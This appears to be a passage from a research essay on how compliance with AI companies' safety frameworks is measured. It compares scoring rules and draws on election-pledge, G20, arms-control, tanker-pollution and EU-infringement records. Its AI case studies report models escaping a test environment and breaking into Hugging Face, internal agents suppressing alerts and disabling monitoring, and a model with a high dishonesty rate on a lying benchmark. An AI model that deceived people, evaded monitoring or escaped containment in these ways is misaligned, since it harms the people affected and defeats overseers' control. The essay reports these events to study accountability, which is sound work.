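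The same default in a study of safety frameworks would favour developers with weak models. Their conditional provisions would all count as kept because nothing had triggered them, while a developer whose models had triggered the provisions could lose points, even if both treated their promises the same way.

#### Vague indicators, strict and lenient criteria

In one sentence of the commitments, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues found all four parts difficult to judge, and asked what would count as satisfactory protection of children. They awarded points for constructive steps, even when a company's other conduct suggested the opposite.

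Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual exploitation, and with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. But Meta also uses end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message and so prevents the detection of child exploitation on its platforms. Whether that breaks a promise to protect children is open to argument, since encryption also protects children's private messages. The study could award the point without settling this, because its rule passes any company that takes one recognised step. After that, almost nothing else the company does can lose it the point, so breaches of this provision are very unlikely to be recorded.

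Vague wording did not always lead to lenient scoring, and scores for the other parts of the sentence varied. Of the 16 companies, 12 passed on safety research, 11 on protecting children and 10 on privacy, but only Google and Inflection passed on empowering trust and safety teams. To pass that indicator, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, but it failed because the scorers found no mention of a trust and safety team.

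The same happened with a promise to help citizens understand AI. No company passed, because the scorers required lasting programmes that explained the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. OpenAI and Microsoft's $2 million fund for AI education did not count because its stated purpose covered only capabilities.

Vague wording leaves scorers to decide how much is enough, and a provision's score depends heavily on that decision, so the error can go in either direction. This study shows how vague commitments can score higher if scorers accept any positive step as sufficient, and how a demand for specific public proof can push their scores down to zero. It does not support the claim that vague commitments score higher in general. The average for the commitment that contains the "commit generally" sentence was 55 per cent, close to the average for all indicators.

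#### The same scores under other rules

Wang and colleagues published a justification for every score, so readers can test other scoring rules. For 10 of Adobe's 19 zeros, and 6 of the 17 given to the language model developer Cohere, the only justification is that the scorers found no evidence. Cohere also received four points for provenance by default, while Adobe, which makes image models, earned its four.

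| Treatment | Adobe | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own rule | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Drop the "no evidence" zeros | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| Count the "no evidence" zeros as kept | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| Drop only the default points for provenance | 36.7% | 34.6% |

Cohere is almost 7 points ahead under the study's rule and behind under each of the alternatives. Two of the reversed gaps are tiny, and another reader might sort the justifications a little differently. The comparison also doesn't test vague wording against precise wording, because both companies made the same commitments. Still, it shows that switching between reasonable scoring rules can reverse the order of real organisations, as it did in the invented example above.

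#### Recommendations for future commitments

The paper ends by recommending that governments negotiating such commitments word each one precisely, stating the goal and the evidence that would show completion. It also recommends fitting commitments to what each company does, so that companies without their own models don't promise to guard model weights, and requiring public proof, such as a transparency report six months after the promise. These changes would remove undetermined cases caused by unclear wording, provisions that don't apply, and hidden conduct, respectively.

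Wang and colleagues cite two partial models. One is the set of 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which give Meta and Microsoft different duties. The other is a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such pages make a coder's search much easier, but they record what a company believes it has done. Meta, for instance, said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publicly releasing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that because they required companies to share more than they had already made public. More disclosure would not have settled this disagreement, since both sides knew what Meta had released and differed over what the commitment meant.

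### Election pledges, summits and arms control

Political scientists who study election promises avoid most undetermined cases by leaving out vague promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* by Thomson and colleagues (2016), the first large-scale comparison with common definitions, covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. It counts only commitments detailed enough for researchers to test after the election whether the party had fulfilled them. The study found that many parties that enter government are highly likely to fulfil their pledges, contrary to the common view of parties as promise breakers.

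That finding applies to testable pledges. Voters who think politicians break their word may also be thinking of promises of a fairer country or a stronger economy, which the researchers had good reason to leave out. Some evidence suggests that ordinary readers define promises differently from researchers. In a doctoral thesis, Mueller compared how nine pledge scholars and more than 90 paid online workers classified sentences as promises, and found that the scholars defined promises much more narrowly. The gap shrank once Mueller accounted for how vague people found each sentence.

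The filter also lets some doubtful cases through. *Narrow but underdetermined*, an article on the same research tradition, uses examples from a real coding process to argue that defining a pledge as a clear commitment to a verifiable action or outcome is less straightforward than it appears. Coders, it argues, still have to interpret both what a party promised and whether it delivered.

Filtering out pledges that are too vague to test makes a pledge study more reliable, but the study then cannot compare vague promises with precise ones. A study of safety frameworks that followed this convention would skip provisions with words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" when its coders found them too loose to test. Two developers could then have the same compliance rate although one had made forty testable promises and the other four. Publishing the number of excluded provisions beside the rate would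 at least let readers see the difference.

Researchers at the University of Toronto have tracked the promises of G7 summits since 1996 and later added the G20. They combine several rules, set out in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A promise counts as a commitment only if it is specific enough to measure, and aims such as "peace" or "prosperity" are usually too general on their own. Clarity, ambition and timeliness are among the criteria for choosing which commitments to assess. As in pledge research, these rules exclude much of the vaguest language before scoring begins.

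Coders give each government +1 for full or nearly full compliance, −1 for complete or nearly complete failure, and 0 for two situations in between. One is a "work in progress", which the government has started but not finished by the next summit. The other is an "inability to commit", where something outside the executive branch, such as a hostile legislature, prevents compliance. For publication, the G20 Research Group converts the scores to percentages with the formula $P = 50 \times (S + 1)$, where $S$ is the score, so a 0 becomes 50 per cent.

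Under the manual, a coder who has exhausted every option for research and found nothing either way must give the government a score of −1, the same as for outright failure. The coder must also list the sources consulted, so a careful reader can find these cases and treat them differently. The G20 Research Group cautions that a −1 does not necessarily mean a government was unwilling to comply, since some policies take longer than one summit cycle to carry out and measure.

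If the ten vague provisions from the invented example were G20 commitments, the published rate would depend on why six of them were undetermined. If the coder had found no evidence on any of the six, the average score would be −0.4 and the rate 30 per cent. If all six were unfinished projects, the average would be +0.2 and the rate 60 per cent. The distinction is sensible, because a half-built programme is better evidence of compliance than no evidence at all, but averaging hides it. Two months after the G20's emergency summit of March 2020, Mexico had an average of 0.00 on 11 priority commitments, which was converted to 50 per cent. From that figure alone, a reader cannot tell whether Mexico had started on everything and finished nothing, or had fully met some commitments and failed an equal number.

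In arms control, officials use an older alternative, writing findings without publishing a rate. US law requires an annual report to Congress on how well the United States and other countries comply with arms control agreements. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers the agreements one at a time, with separate entries for individual countries. In the 2024 edition, the department says it relies on facts from US intelligence agencies and on its exchanges with other governments. These sources give it far more information than an academic coder could obtain, although the public sees only what officials can release.

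Officials who write in prose can say that the evidence is insufficient for a finding, and can explain whether they lack information about a country's conduct or disagree with the country about what the treaty requires. They do not have to give the case a score of −1 or 50 per cent. But readers cannot easily compare countries or follow a trend, and a researcher who wanted a compliance rate from these reports would first have to decide how to count the findings that officials left open.

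## Which breaches of AI safety frameworks get recorded

Watchdogs produce the closest equivalent to the State Department's treaty reports for AI safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs Watchtower, a site that logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch follows the safety practices of the leading developers. Together with a few journalists, they have built a public record of perhaps half a dozen disputes. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a developer broke its framework in any of them, so the record consists of allegations, replies and the documents that both sides cite.

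### xAI's deadline and its limit on lying

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with the sentence "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how safety frameworks change, dates the draft to 10 February, which made the update due by 10 May. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, puts the delay at six months, apparently counting from the February deadline that companies had accepted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

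Anyone who looked for the document in June could see that xAI had not published it. The date was clear, but xAI had written only that it "plans" to publish. A company that changes its plans has not strictly broken its word, so a lenient coder could refuse to score the delay as a breach.

xAI's August framework set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as the condition for deploying a model. MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, which was above the limit.

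xAI argued in the card that the result raised no serious concern, because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. The limit contained no exception for coding models, and Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own. Stein-Perlman pointed out the violation, and The Information reported it under the headline "XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model". The editors could print that as a fact because the rule and the result were both numbers and xAI had published both.

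Under another equally precise limit in the same framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", meaning dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 did not state whether the model had met this limit. Outsiders could not check, because the questions belonged to an internal benchmark that xAI had written with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. If the model breached both limits, only the breach of the first could be recorded.

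The version that xAI (2025) published on 30 December kept the MASK limit. It also contained a clause under which the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", so xAI could have defended another result of 71.9 per cent without claiming an exception for coding. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49 per cent. (The article calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison only makes sense if it is a dishonesty rate.)

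In June 2026 xAI removed its numerical limit on how often a model could lie in MASK tests. Zhu quotes the replacement, under which xAI uses criteria "incorporating a margin of security" to judge whether each risk is acceptable. xAI published no account of the change. A model that lied in 71.9 per cent of the tests would no longer clearly breach the framework. The loss to safety may be small, because a model could lie in 49 per cent of the tests and still meet the old limit, but outsiders have lost one of the few rules they could check.

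### OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first launch the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and concealment of their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

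The two sides hardly disagreed about what OpenAI had done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not stop actions as they happened, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

In its defence, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in a note in the card. It said it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and promised to make this explicit in a later version. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two other commentators on AI safety,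 reached the same conclusion.

The dispute arose the first time a launch triggered the provision. Until then, nobody had needed to know exactly what it required, and a coder could easily have classified it as precise. Afterwards, the company had a reason to call it vague. Researchers who compare vague and precise provisions should therefore classify the wording before they look at the conduct. If they count a developer's objection as evidence of vagueness, they will move contested breaches into the vague group, where coders are least likely to record them, and leave only uncontested breaches in the precise group.

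Under OpenAI's reading, compliance still depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company wrote that it lacked robust tests for this. It used substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, and told Nolan that it had found no such autonomy, based on these tests and its internal experts' judgement. The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside laboratory's test of multi-stage attacks.

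OpenAI handled the two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as having High cyber capability, without proof, because it could not rule that out. It also could not rule out long-range autonomy with a robust test, but it treated the lack of evidence as enough to make the safeguards unnecessary. A coder faces the same choices with an undetermined case, but here the developer made them for its own framework. If OpenAI had applied the cautious rule to both, its own reading would have required the safeguards.

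An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *Fortune*, which published Nolan's article, later changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim. The change was fair to OpenAI, but the framework's ambiguous wording meant that *Fortune* reported a disagreement where it might have reported a breach, even though the conduct was public.

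### Google's "meaningful new capabilities"

Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

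When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, which would make Google's first answer wrong. Google had not confirmed this in the replies Gallagher quotes. The account comes from the organisation that made the complaint.

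A score that more than doubles looks like a "material increase in performance", but Google could answer that one reasoning test reveals little about dangerous capabilities. The second reply raises a different problem, because the words Gallagher quotes require Google to evaluate the model, while the Midas Project had asked about publication. If Google ran the extra tests privately and on time, it may have kept this commitment even on its critics' reading of "material". Outsiders would need the dates and contents of those tests to know.

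### The Hugging Face incident and the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

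ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* includes OpenAI's definition. A model qualifies if it can create working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models met the definition, but acknowledged that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. The attack might not have used the most severe kinds of flaw, such as those that give an intruder control of a computer's operating system. The definition also concerns what a model can do across many systems, which a single break-in cannot establish. The break-in could satisfy the alternative test if Hugging Face counts as a hardened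 target and the strategy as new, but both terms are also open to argument.

OpenAI would be in breach if it continued development without the required safeguards after a model reached Critical. So even if the models plainly reached that level, a coder would still need to know what work continued afterwards and when OpenAI knew they had reached it.

Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July attack had reportedly operated on their own for days. If so, OpenAI could not use the same defence for them, and the safeguards against misaligned behaviour in internal use should have applied even on its own reading. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level but promised a technical report. In August it published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),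 which includes a section on how far its safeguards had covered internal evaluations.

OpenAI did discuss the Critical level for a different model, Astra, which was then in development. In early August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and that it had paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that this was a preliminary assessment and that Astra had played no part in the attack. Later that month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that dated largely from 2023. A coder scoring the July conduct will therefore need the text of the framework from before the rewrite.

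California has since taken legal action against OpenAI, but the case may never settle whether the company complied with its framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. The suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports, and no court has yet tested the allegations. A judge could decide the nuisance claim without deciding whether any model reached Critical. The allegation that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*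 (2026), is closer to the question of compliance because it compares those promises with the company's conduct.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and worked constructively with the state. In his complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, Bonta describes the company's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. He also wrote that the full extent of OpenAI's legal violations was unknown because of its lack of transparency. Both sides have an interest in how this looks, but if Bonta is right, even state subpoenas have so far produced little more than what a researcher could find online.

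Two days after the suit, OpenAI published a description of its current safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This monitoring is relevant to the safeguards in dispute since February, so a study that scored them in November might reach a different result from one done in July. The new monitoring is not evidence about whether OpenAI complied earlier.

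### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from 2023 and is voluntary. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a shorter Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) to satisfy the new law. Gallagher complains that only the FCF is legally binding, and that it is vague and discretionary where the RSP is detailed.

Zhu quotes passages on security testing from both documents that partly support this. In the RSP of May 2025, Anthropic committed to developing plans for auditing its security. It expected these to include "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls" and tests by specialists with a reputation in the industry. The FCF of July 2026 describes controls that are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". An insider could show fairly easily that no sampling-based audit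 had taken place, but would find it much harder to show that testing was not "regular".

The contrast is smaller than Gallagher suggests. The RSP passage also has loose terms, such as "appropriate cadence", and it records only what Anthropic expected the plans to contain. The FCF states the testing as a fact, which makes the commitment firmer but less detailed. It also includes a more precise promise than most, to publish a changelog with reasons within thirty days of any material update. Both passages on security concern conduct that outsiders can't see, so a breach of either is unlikely to be recorded.

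The RSP has become looser. The May 2025 version committed Anthropic to pause training in certain circumstances if a new model's capabilities outpaced its security measures. Version 3.0, from February 2026, requires a delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". To show a breach, an outsider would need to know the state of Anthropic's models and what evidence it has about its competitors' models.

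Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite, which Zhu quotes, describes the aim as "more realistic unilateral commitments" that are difficult but achievable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a commercially devastating slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But if a company did yield to it, the breach would lie in a private judgement about what the model could do, rather than in the public release of a model that should have waited. A breach of a precise and costly rule can therefore be unlikely to be detected if the developer decides whether the rule applies.

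Those reasons explain the looser RSP better than the existence of a separate legal document does. A company has a motive to keep the legal document short, since any sentence in it could lead to a fine. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the FCF, because it was easy to satisfy. If so, a high score would be accurate, without the inflation described earlier.

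OpenAI may now have a similar arrangement. In February, Nolan reported that OpenAI's safety commitments were legally binding in California, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. She does not explain the change. Between the two articles, on 28 May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which Zhu lists as a companion to the Preparedness Framework. A coder would have to settle which document the law covers before counting legal breaches.

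Zhu found that the changelog for Anthropic's FCF listed four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic's portal no longer held the first three. A researcher judging Anthropic's conduct in April 2026 could read a summary of the rules in force at the time, but could not download the rules themselves from the portal.

### The cases side by side

The next table includes three provisions with no publicly alleged breach in the sources above, to show what a list of disputes leaves out.

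| Provision | Wording | Visibility from outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: updated framework within three months | Precise date, weak verb | Visible | Missed by 102 days |
| xAI: under 50% dishonesty on MASK | Precise | Visible, because xAI published the result | Exceeded; xAI played down the result |
| xAI: under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | Precise | Hidden | No allegation |
| xAI: "appropriate" information security | Vague | Hidden | No allegation |
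| OpenAI: safeguards for High cyber models in internal use | Disputed | Mostly visible, because OpenAI described its monitoring | Alleged and denied |
| Google: evaluation after a "material increase in performance" | Vague | Launch visible, tests hidden | Alleged; Google said it had run extra tests |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Partly vague | Attack visible, capabilities and later work mostly hidden | Experts raised the question; OpenAI did not answer Nolan |
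| Anthropic: security controls "regularly tested" | Vague | Hidden | No allegation |

The pattern partly fits the argument about detection. The two clearest breaches concern a date and a number, and outsiders could see both. The three allegations about looser wording remain unresolved. Watchdogs spent a good deal of effort on loose wording but could not turn an allegation into an accepted breach. The loss in these cases comes mainly at the coder's step described earlier, while the hidden xAI and Anthropic provisions never reach that step.

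Developers supplied much of the evidence against themselves. xAI published the 71.9 per cent figure, and OpenAI disclosed the limits of its monitoring. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the Attorney General's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Associated Press reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the cases of xAI's limit and OpenAI's monitoring, the developer gave the facts but denied the breach or did not mention it, and a watchdog had to connect the facts to a provision. The press accounts do not link each of the 80 incidents to a provision.

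Openness can therefore count against a company. xAI could have avoided its clearest recorded breach by leaving one figure out of a model card, as it did with the restricted queries. Breaches can also come to light through staff reports. xAI lets employees report concerns about non-adherence anonymously, and Anthropic has a policy on reporting non-compliance with the RSP. Management may learn of more breaches this way without any being added to the public record.

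### From a list of cases to a compliance rate

The table cannot show whether developers break precise promises more often than vague ones. It contains disputes and a few examples chosen for contrast, and does not count the provisions that developers could have broken. Comparing compliance rates would require that count for vague and precise provisions separately.

Zhu's study, which identified 43 commitments in xAI's framework of August 2025, allows a rough illustration. The public record contains one clear breach of that framework, the MASK result. Counting every other commitment as kept would give xAI 98 per cent compliance. If outsiders could confirm that xAI had kept 10 commitments but could not tell whether it had kept the other 32, the worst-case bounds on its compliance would run from 23 to 98 per cent.

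The compliance rate for precise commitments is no easier to obtain. If 5 of the 43 commitments were precise, one breach would put their measured compliance at 80 per cent, and if 20 were precise, at 95 per cent. The vague commitments, with no recorded breach, would score 100 per cent in either case. They would rank higher because of a single breach, which became visible because xAI chose to publish a number.

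Trackers also tend to find breaches that are easy to check and that involve prominent companies. A small organisation can check a date in minutes, while an argument about a "material increase" takes repeated correspondence with a company's press office. Gallagher's article covers four prominent developers, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, while twelve developers in Zhu's corpus have published frameworks. Smaller developers such as Naver or G42 may be absent from this record because they complied well, or because nobody has looked as closely. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of the White House commitments by scoring every company on the same list.

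Zhu's corpus, from September 2026, could supply such a list for safety frameworks. It holds the public versions that Zhu could retrieve of all twelve developers' frameworks, with dates and digital fingerprints that reveal any later change to a file. For the seven developers with more than one labelled version, Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments, recording whether each was unchanged, stronger, weaker, moved, removed or new. These codes don't show whether the developer kept the commitment.

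In the study, 392 material changes came with some published account, but for 64 per cent of them the account did not make clear which commitment had changed and in what direction. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers left 70 per cent of weakenings unclear, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The gap narrows to 33 against 30 per cent under a lenient standard that accepts a mention of the general topic.

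A compliance study can go wrong by judging earlier conduct against the latest text. A coder who judged Grok Code Fast 1 against xAI's framework of June 2026 would find no MASK limit to apply. Google DeepMind made a similar change when it removed the example "2x" from a threshold for faster AI development, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". Zhu warns that an auditor who uses only the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". The dated versions let a coder apply the rule that was in force at the time of the conduct.

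Before using the corpus as a denominator, a researcher would still have to remove repeated commitments, establish when each one applied, and code it for precision, visibility and whether events had triggered it. The 710 entries include repeats because a commitment that survives several revisions appears once for each pair of versions. xAI's MASK limit, for instance, appears at least twice.

The number of commitments is uncertain. A Claude model helped Zhu with the first round of coding, and Zhu checked many of the results, but no other person coded the texts independently. Three repeat runs agreed closely on which changes were material, but each began with the original list of commitments, so they do not show that another coder would have divided the documents into the same units. When Zhu instead grouped the 392 changes by section of the document, they became 170 units, and the share that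 readers could not identify fell from 64 to 49 per cent.

A compliance rate would be just as sensitive to how a coder divides the text into commitments. If the coder splits a paragraph on security into ten vague commitments instead of one and counts a numerical limit as one, the vague group gains nine more commitments that can be counted as kept. Zhu did not trace the commitments of the other five developers because each has only one labelled version, so a researcher would have to list them from scratch.

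## Evidence from other fields that recorded breach depends on visibility

xAI's missed deadline and its result on the lying benchmark broke rules that were precise and whose outcomes anyone could see. Those cases therefore can't show whether wording or visibility put the breaches on record. Older fields of regulation offer better comparisons. Some have precise rules that are hard to check, and in others monitoring changed much faster than conduct.

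### Oil from tankers

Oil tankers used to wash their empty tanks with sea water, fill some with more as ballast, and pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. The teaching case *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) estimates that about 0.4 per cent of a cargo clung to the tanks, or 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker. Across the world's fleet, this put a million tons or more into the sea each year.

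MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limits what a captain may discharge and also requires equipment that reduces the oily waste.

| Rule | Requirement | How outsiders can find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal limit | No visible trace of oil within 50 miles of the coast or in protected areas | Air and naval patrols |
| Rate limit | At most 60 litres of oil per mile elsewhere | Air and naval patrols |
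| Total limit | At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity on one ballast voyage | Inspection in oil-exporting ports, where clean tanks give a breach away |
| Equipment rule | Separate ballast tanks, a system that washes tanks with crude oil, or both, depending on the ship's age | Inspection in any port, or during construction |

All these rules are fairly precise. The total limit for the average tanker comes to less than 7 of the 400 tons, so a captain who obeyed it would keep more than 98 per cent of the oil out of the sea.

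The rules differ more in how long the evidence lasts. A patrol has to be in the right place while the oil is still on the water, but inspectors can find a missing ballast tank at any port. If they check a ship at one port call in ten, chosen at random, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding the missing tank over 20 calls. A breach of the total limit leaves evidence only until the ship loads its next cargo, and only officials in the exporting country are there to see it.

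*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found far higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the limit on discharges. On cost alone, one would expect the opposite. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner, while careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 worth of oil a voyage. Oil companies supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states objected to the equipment rule. But the saving mattered less to independent shipowners carrying someone else's oil, and Mitchell holds that owners had strong economic incentives to break both rules.

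The observability bias can't explain this result. Any undetected discharges would have made the discharge limit look better kept than it was, so the true gap would have been wider than the measured one.

The tanker case adds a complication to the earlier arithmetic. Visibility raises the detection probability, but it can also lower the breach rate, because owners who expect inspectors to catch them are more likely to comply. The net effect on measured compliance depends on how strongly visibility deters, as these invented figures show:

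| | Hidden rule | Visible rule, weaker deterrence | Visible rule, stronger deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach rate | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| Detection probability | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Measured compliance | 95% | 90.5% | 97% |
| True compliance | 50% | 90% | 97% |

In the middle column, visibility cuts the breach rate from 50 to 10 per cent, yet the visible rule still scores below the hidden one. A compliance study could therefore give a rule a lower score because it is enforceable, even when enforceability has reduced breaches. In the last column, deterrence is strong enough for the visible rule to score better on both measures, as the equipment rule did.

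The two rules Mitchell compares applied to the same countries over the same period, but they differed in more than visibility. Mitchell also credits the equipment rule with credible sanctions, lower costs for governments, which could use existing inspection systems, and a design that prevented violations rather than deterring them. A port state could detain a ship without the right equipment, while a captain who broke the rate limit on the open sea could be prosecuted only in the country where the ship was registered.

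The case provides little evidence about vague wording, because none of the rules is very vague. But the limit of 60 litres per mile, like xAI's limit on restricted queries, shows that a rule can be exact and still very hard for outsiders to check.

High compliance with a visible rule may also be weak evidence that the rule achieved its purpose. Riviera's *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges*, a trade-press article, criticises regulators for judging ballast-water treatment systems by their certificates instead of by what ships discharge. Similarly, an AI developer can keep a promise to run a named safety test even if the test is too weak to find the danger.

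### Infringements of European Union law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can open infringement proceedings against a member state that it believes has broken EU law. It opened more than 15,700 between 1978 and 1999. In *Non-compliance in the European Union*, Börzel (2001) argued that these proceedings covered only a fraction of the violations and that no data measured the actual level of non-compliance. She therefore disagreed with the many officials and academics who took the rising numbers as evidence of a growing compliance problem.

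Much EU law takes the form of directives, which governments must write into national law by a deadline, notifying the Commission when they have done so. If the deadline passes without a notification, the Commission opens proceedings automatically. It can do this without an informant because the missing notification is the evidence.

Faulty application is much harder to find. A country may pass a good law on factory emissions and never inspect the factories. The Commission has too few staff to check, so it relies on governments' own reports, consultants' studies and complaints from the public. Its officials can visit, but the member state can block them. Börzel points out that without monitoring equipment, citizens, the government and the Commission cannot tell whether a country complies with a limit on air or water pollution, even if the limit is exact.

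Failure to write directives into national law by the deadline accounted for more than two-thirds of all cases opened. The rest involved other breaches, including incorrect national laws, faulty application and disobedience of court judgments. These shares don't show that governments missed deadlines more often than they misapplied the law. If the Commission detected 95 per cent of missed deadlines and 10 per cent of all other breaches, a two-to-one ratio in recorded cases would mean that the other breaches were almost five times as common.

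The EU figures also show how a highly visible duty can look worse kept than the law as a whole. In 1998, the twelve longest-standing members had written an average of 96 per cent of directives into national law. In the same year, the Commission opened about 1,100 proceedings of all types. Börzel compares this with at least 146,500 opportunities to break EU law, counting each legal act once for each of the 15 member states. On those figures, governments complied more than 99 per cent of the time. (A chart in the article gives an average of 9.4 per cent for non-compliance on this measure, but the numbers in the text fit that only if the unit is cases per thousand.)

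The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because one counts directives still outstanding and the other counts new proceedings. Börzel doesn't treat the second as a true compliance rate, because she thinks both violations and opportunities for violation were probably far more numerous than those counted. But deadlines are the part of EU law that the Commission can check in full, so anyone comparing the two percentages would conclude that governments are worse at meeting deadlines than at everything else, even if they weren't.

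#### When enforcement changes

The strongest evidence on visibility in Börzel's article comes from changes in enforcement. New proceedings rose by 57 per cent in 1983–84, after the Commission adopted a stricter approach. They rose by another 40 per cent in 1991–92, when the Commission and the Court of Justice were pressing governments to carry out the single-market programme.

In 1996 the Commission reformed its first letters to governments, restating that they were requests for comment and not warnings, so that officials could send them sooner. The number of proceedings rose by 28 per cent in 1996–97, to a peak of 1,461, and then settled at around 1,100 a year. Governments are unlikely to have behaved so much worse and then improved again. If their conduct didn't change, the reform alone made a given breach 28 per cent more likely to enter the statistics.

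Some increases had other causes. Proceedings rose by 223 between 1989 and 1990, and Greece, Spain and Portugal accounted for the whole increase. Börzel attributes this to the end of the "period of grace" that the Commission allows new members. More countries were now subject to proceedings. But the grace period was also an enforcement decision, and it made any breaches during that time less likely to appear in the figures.

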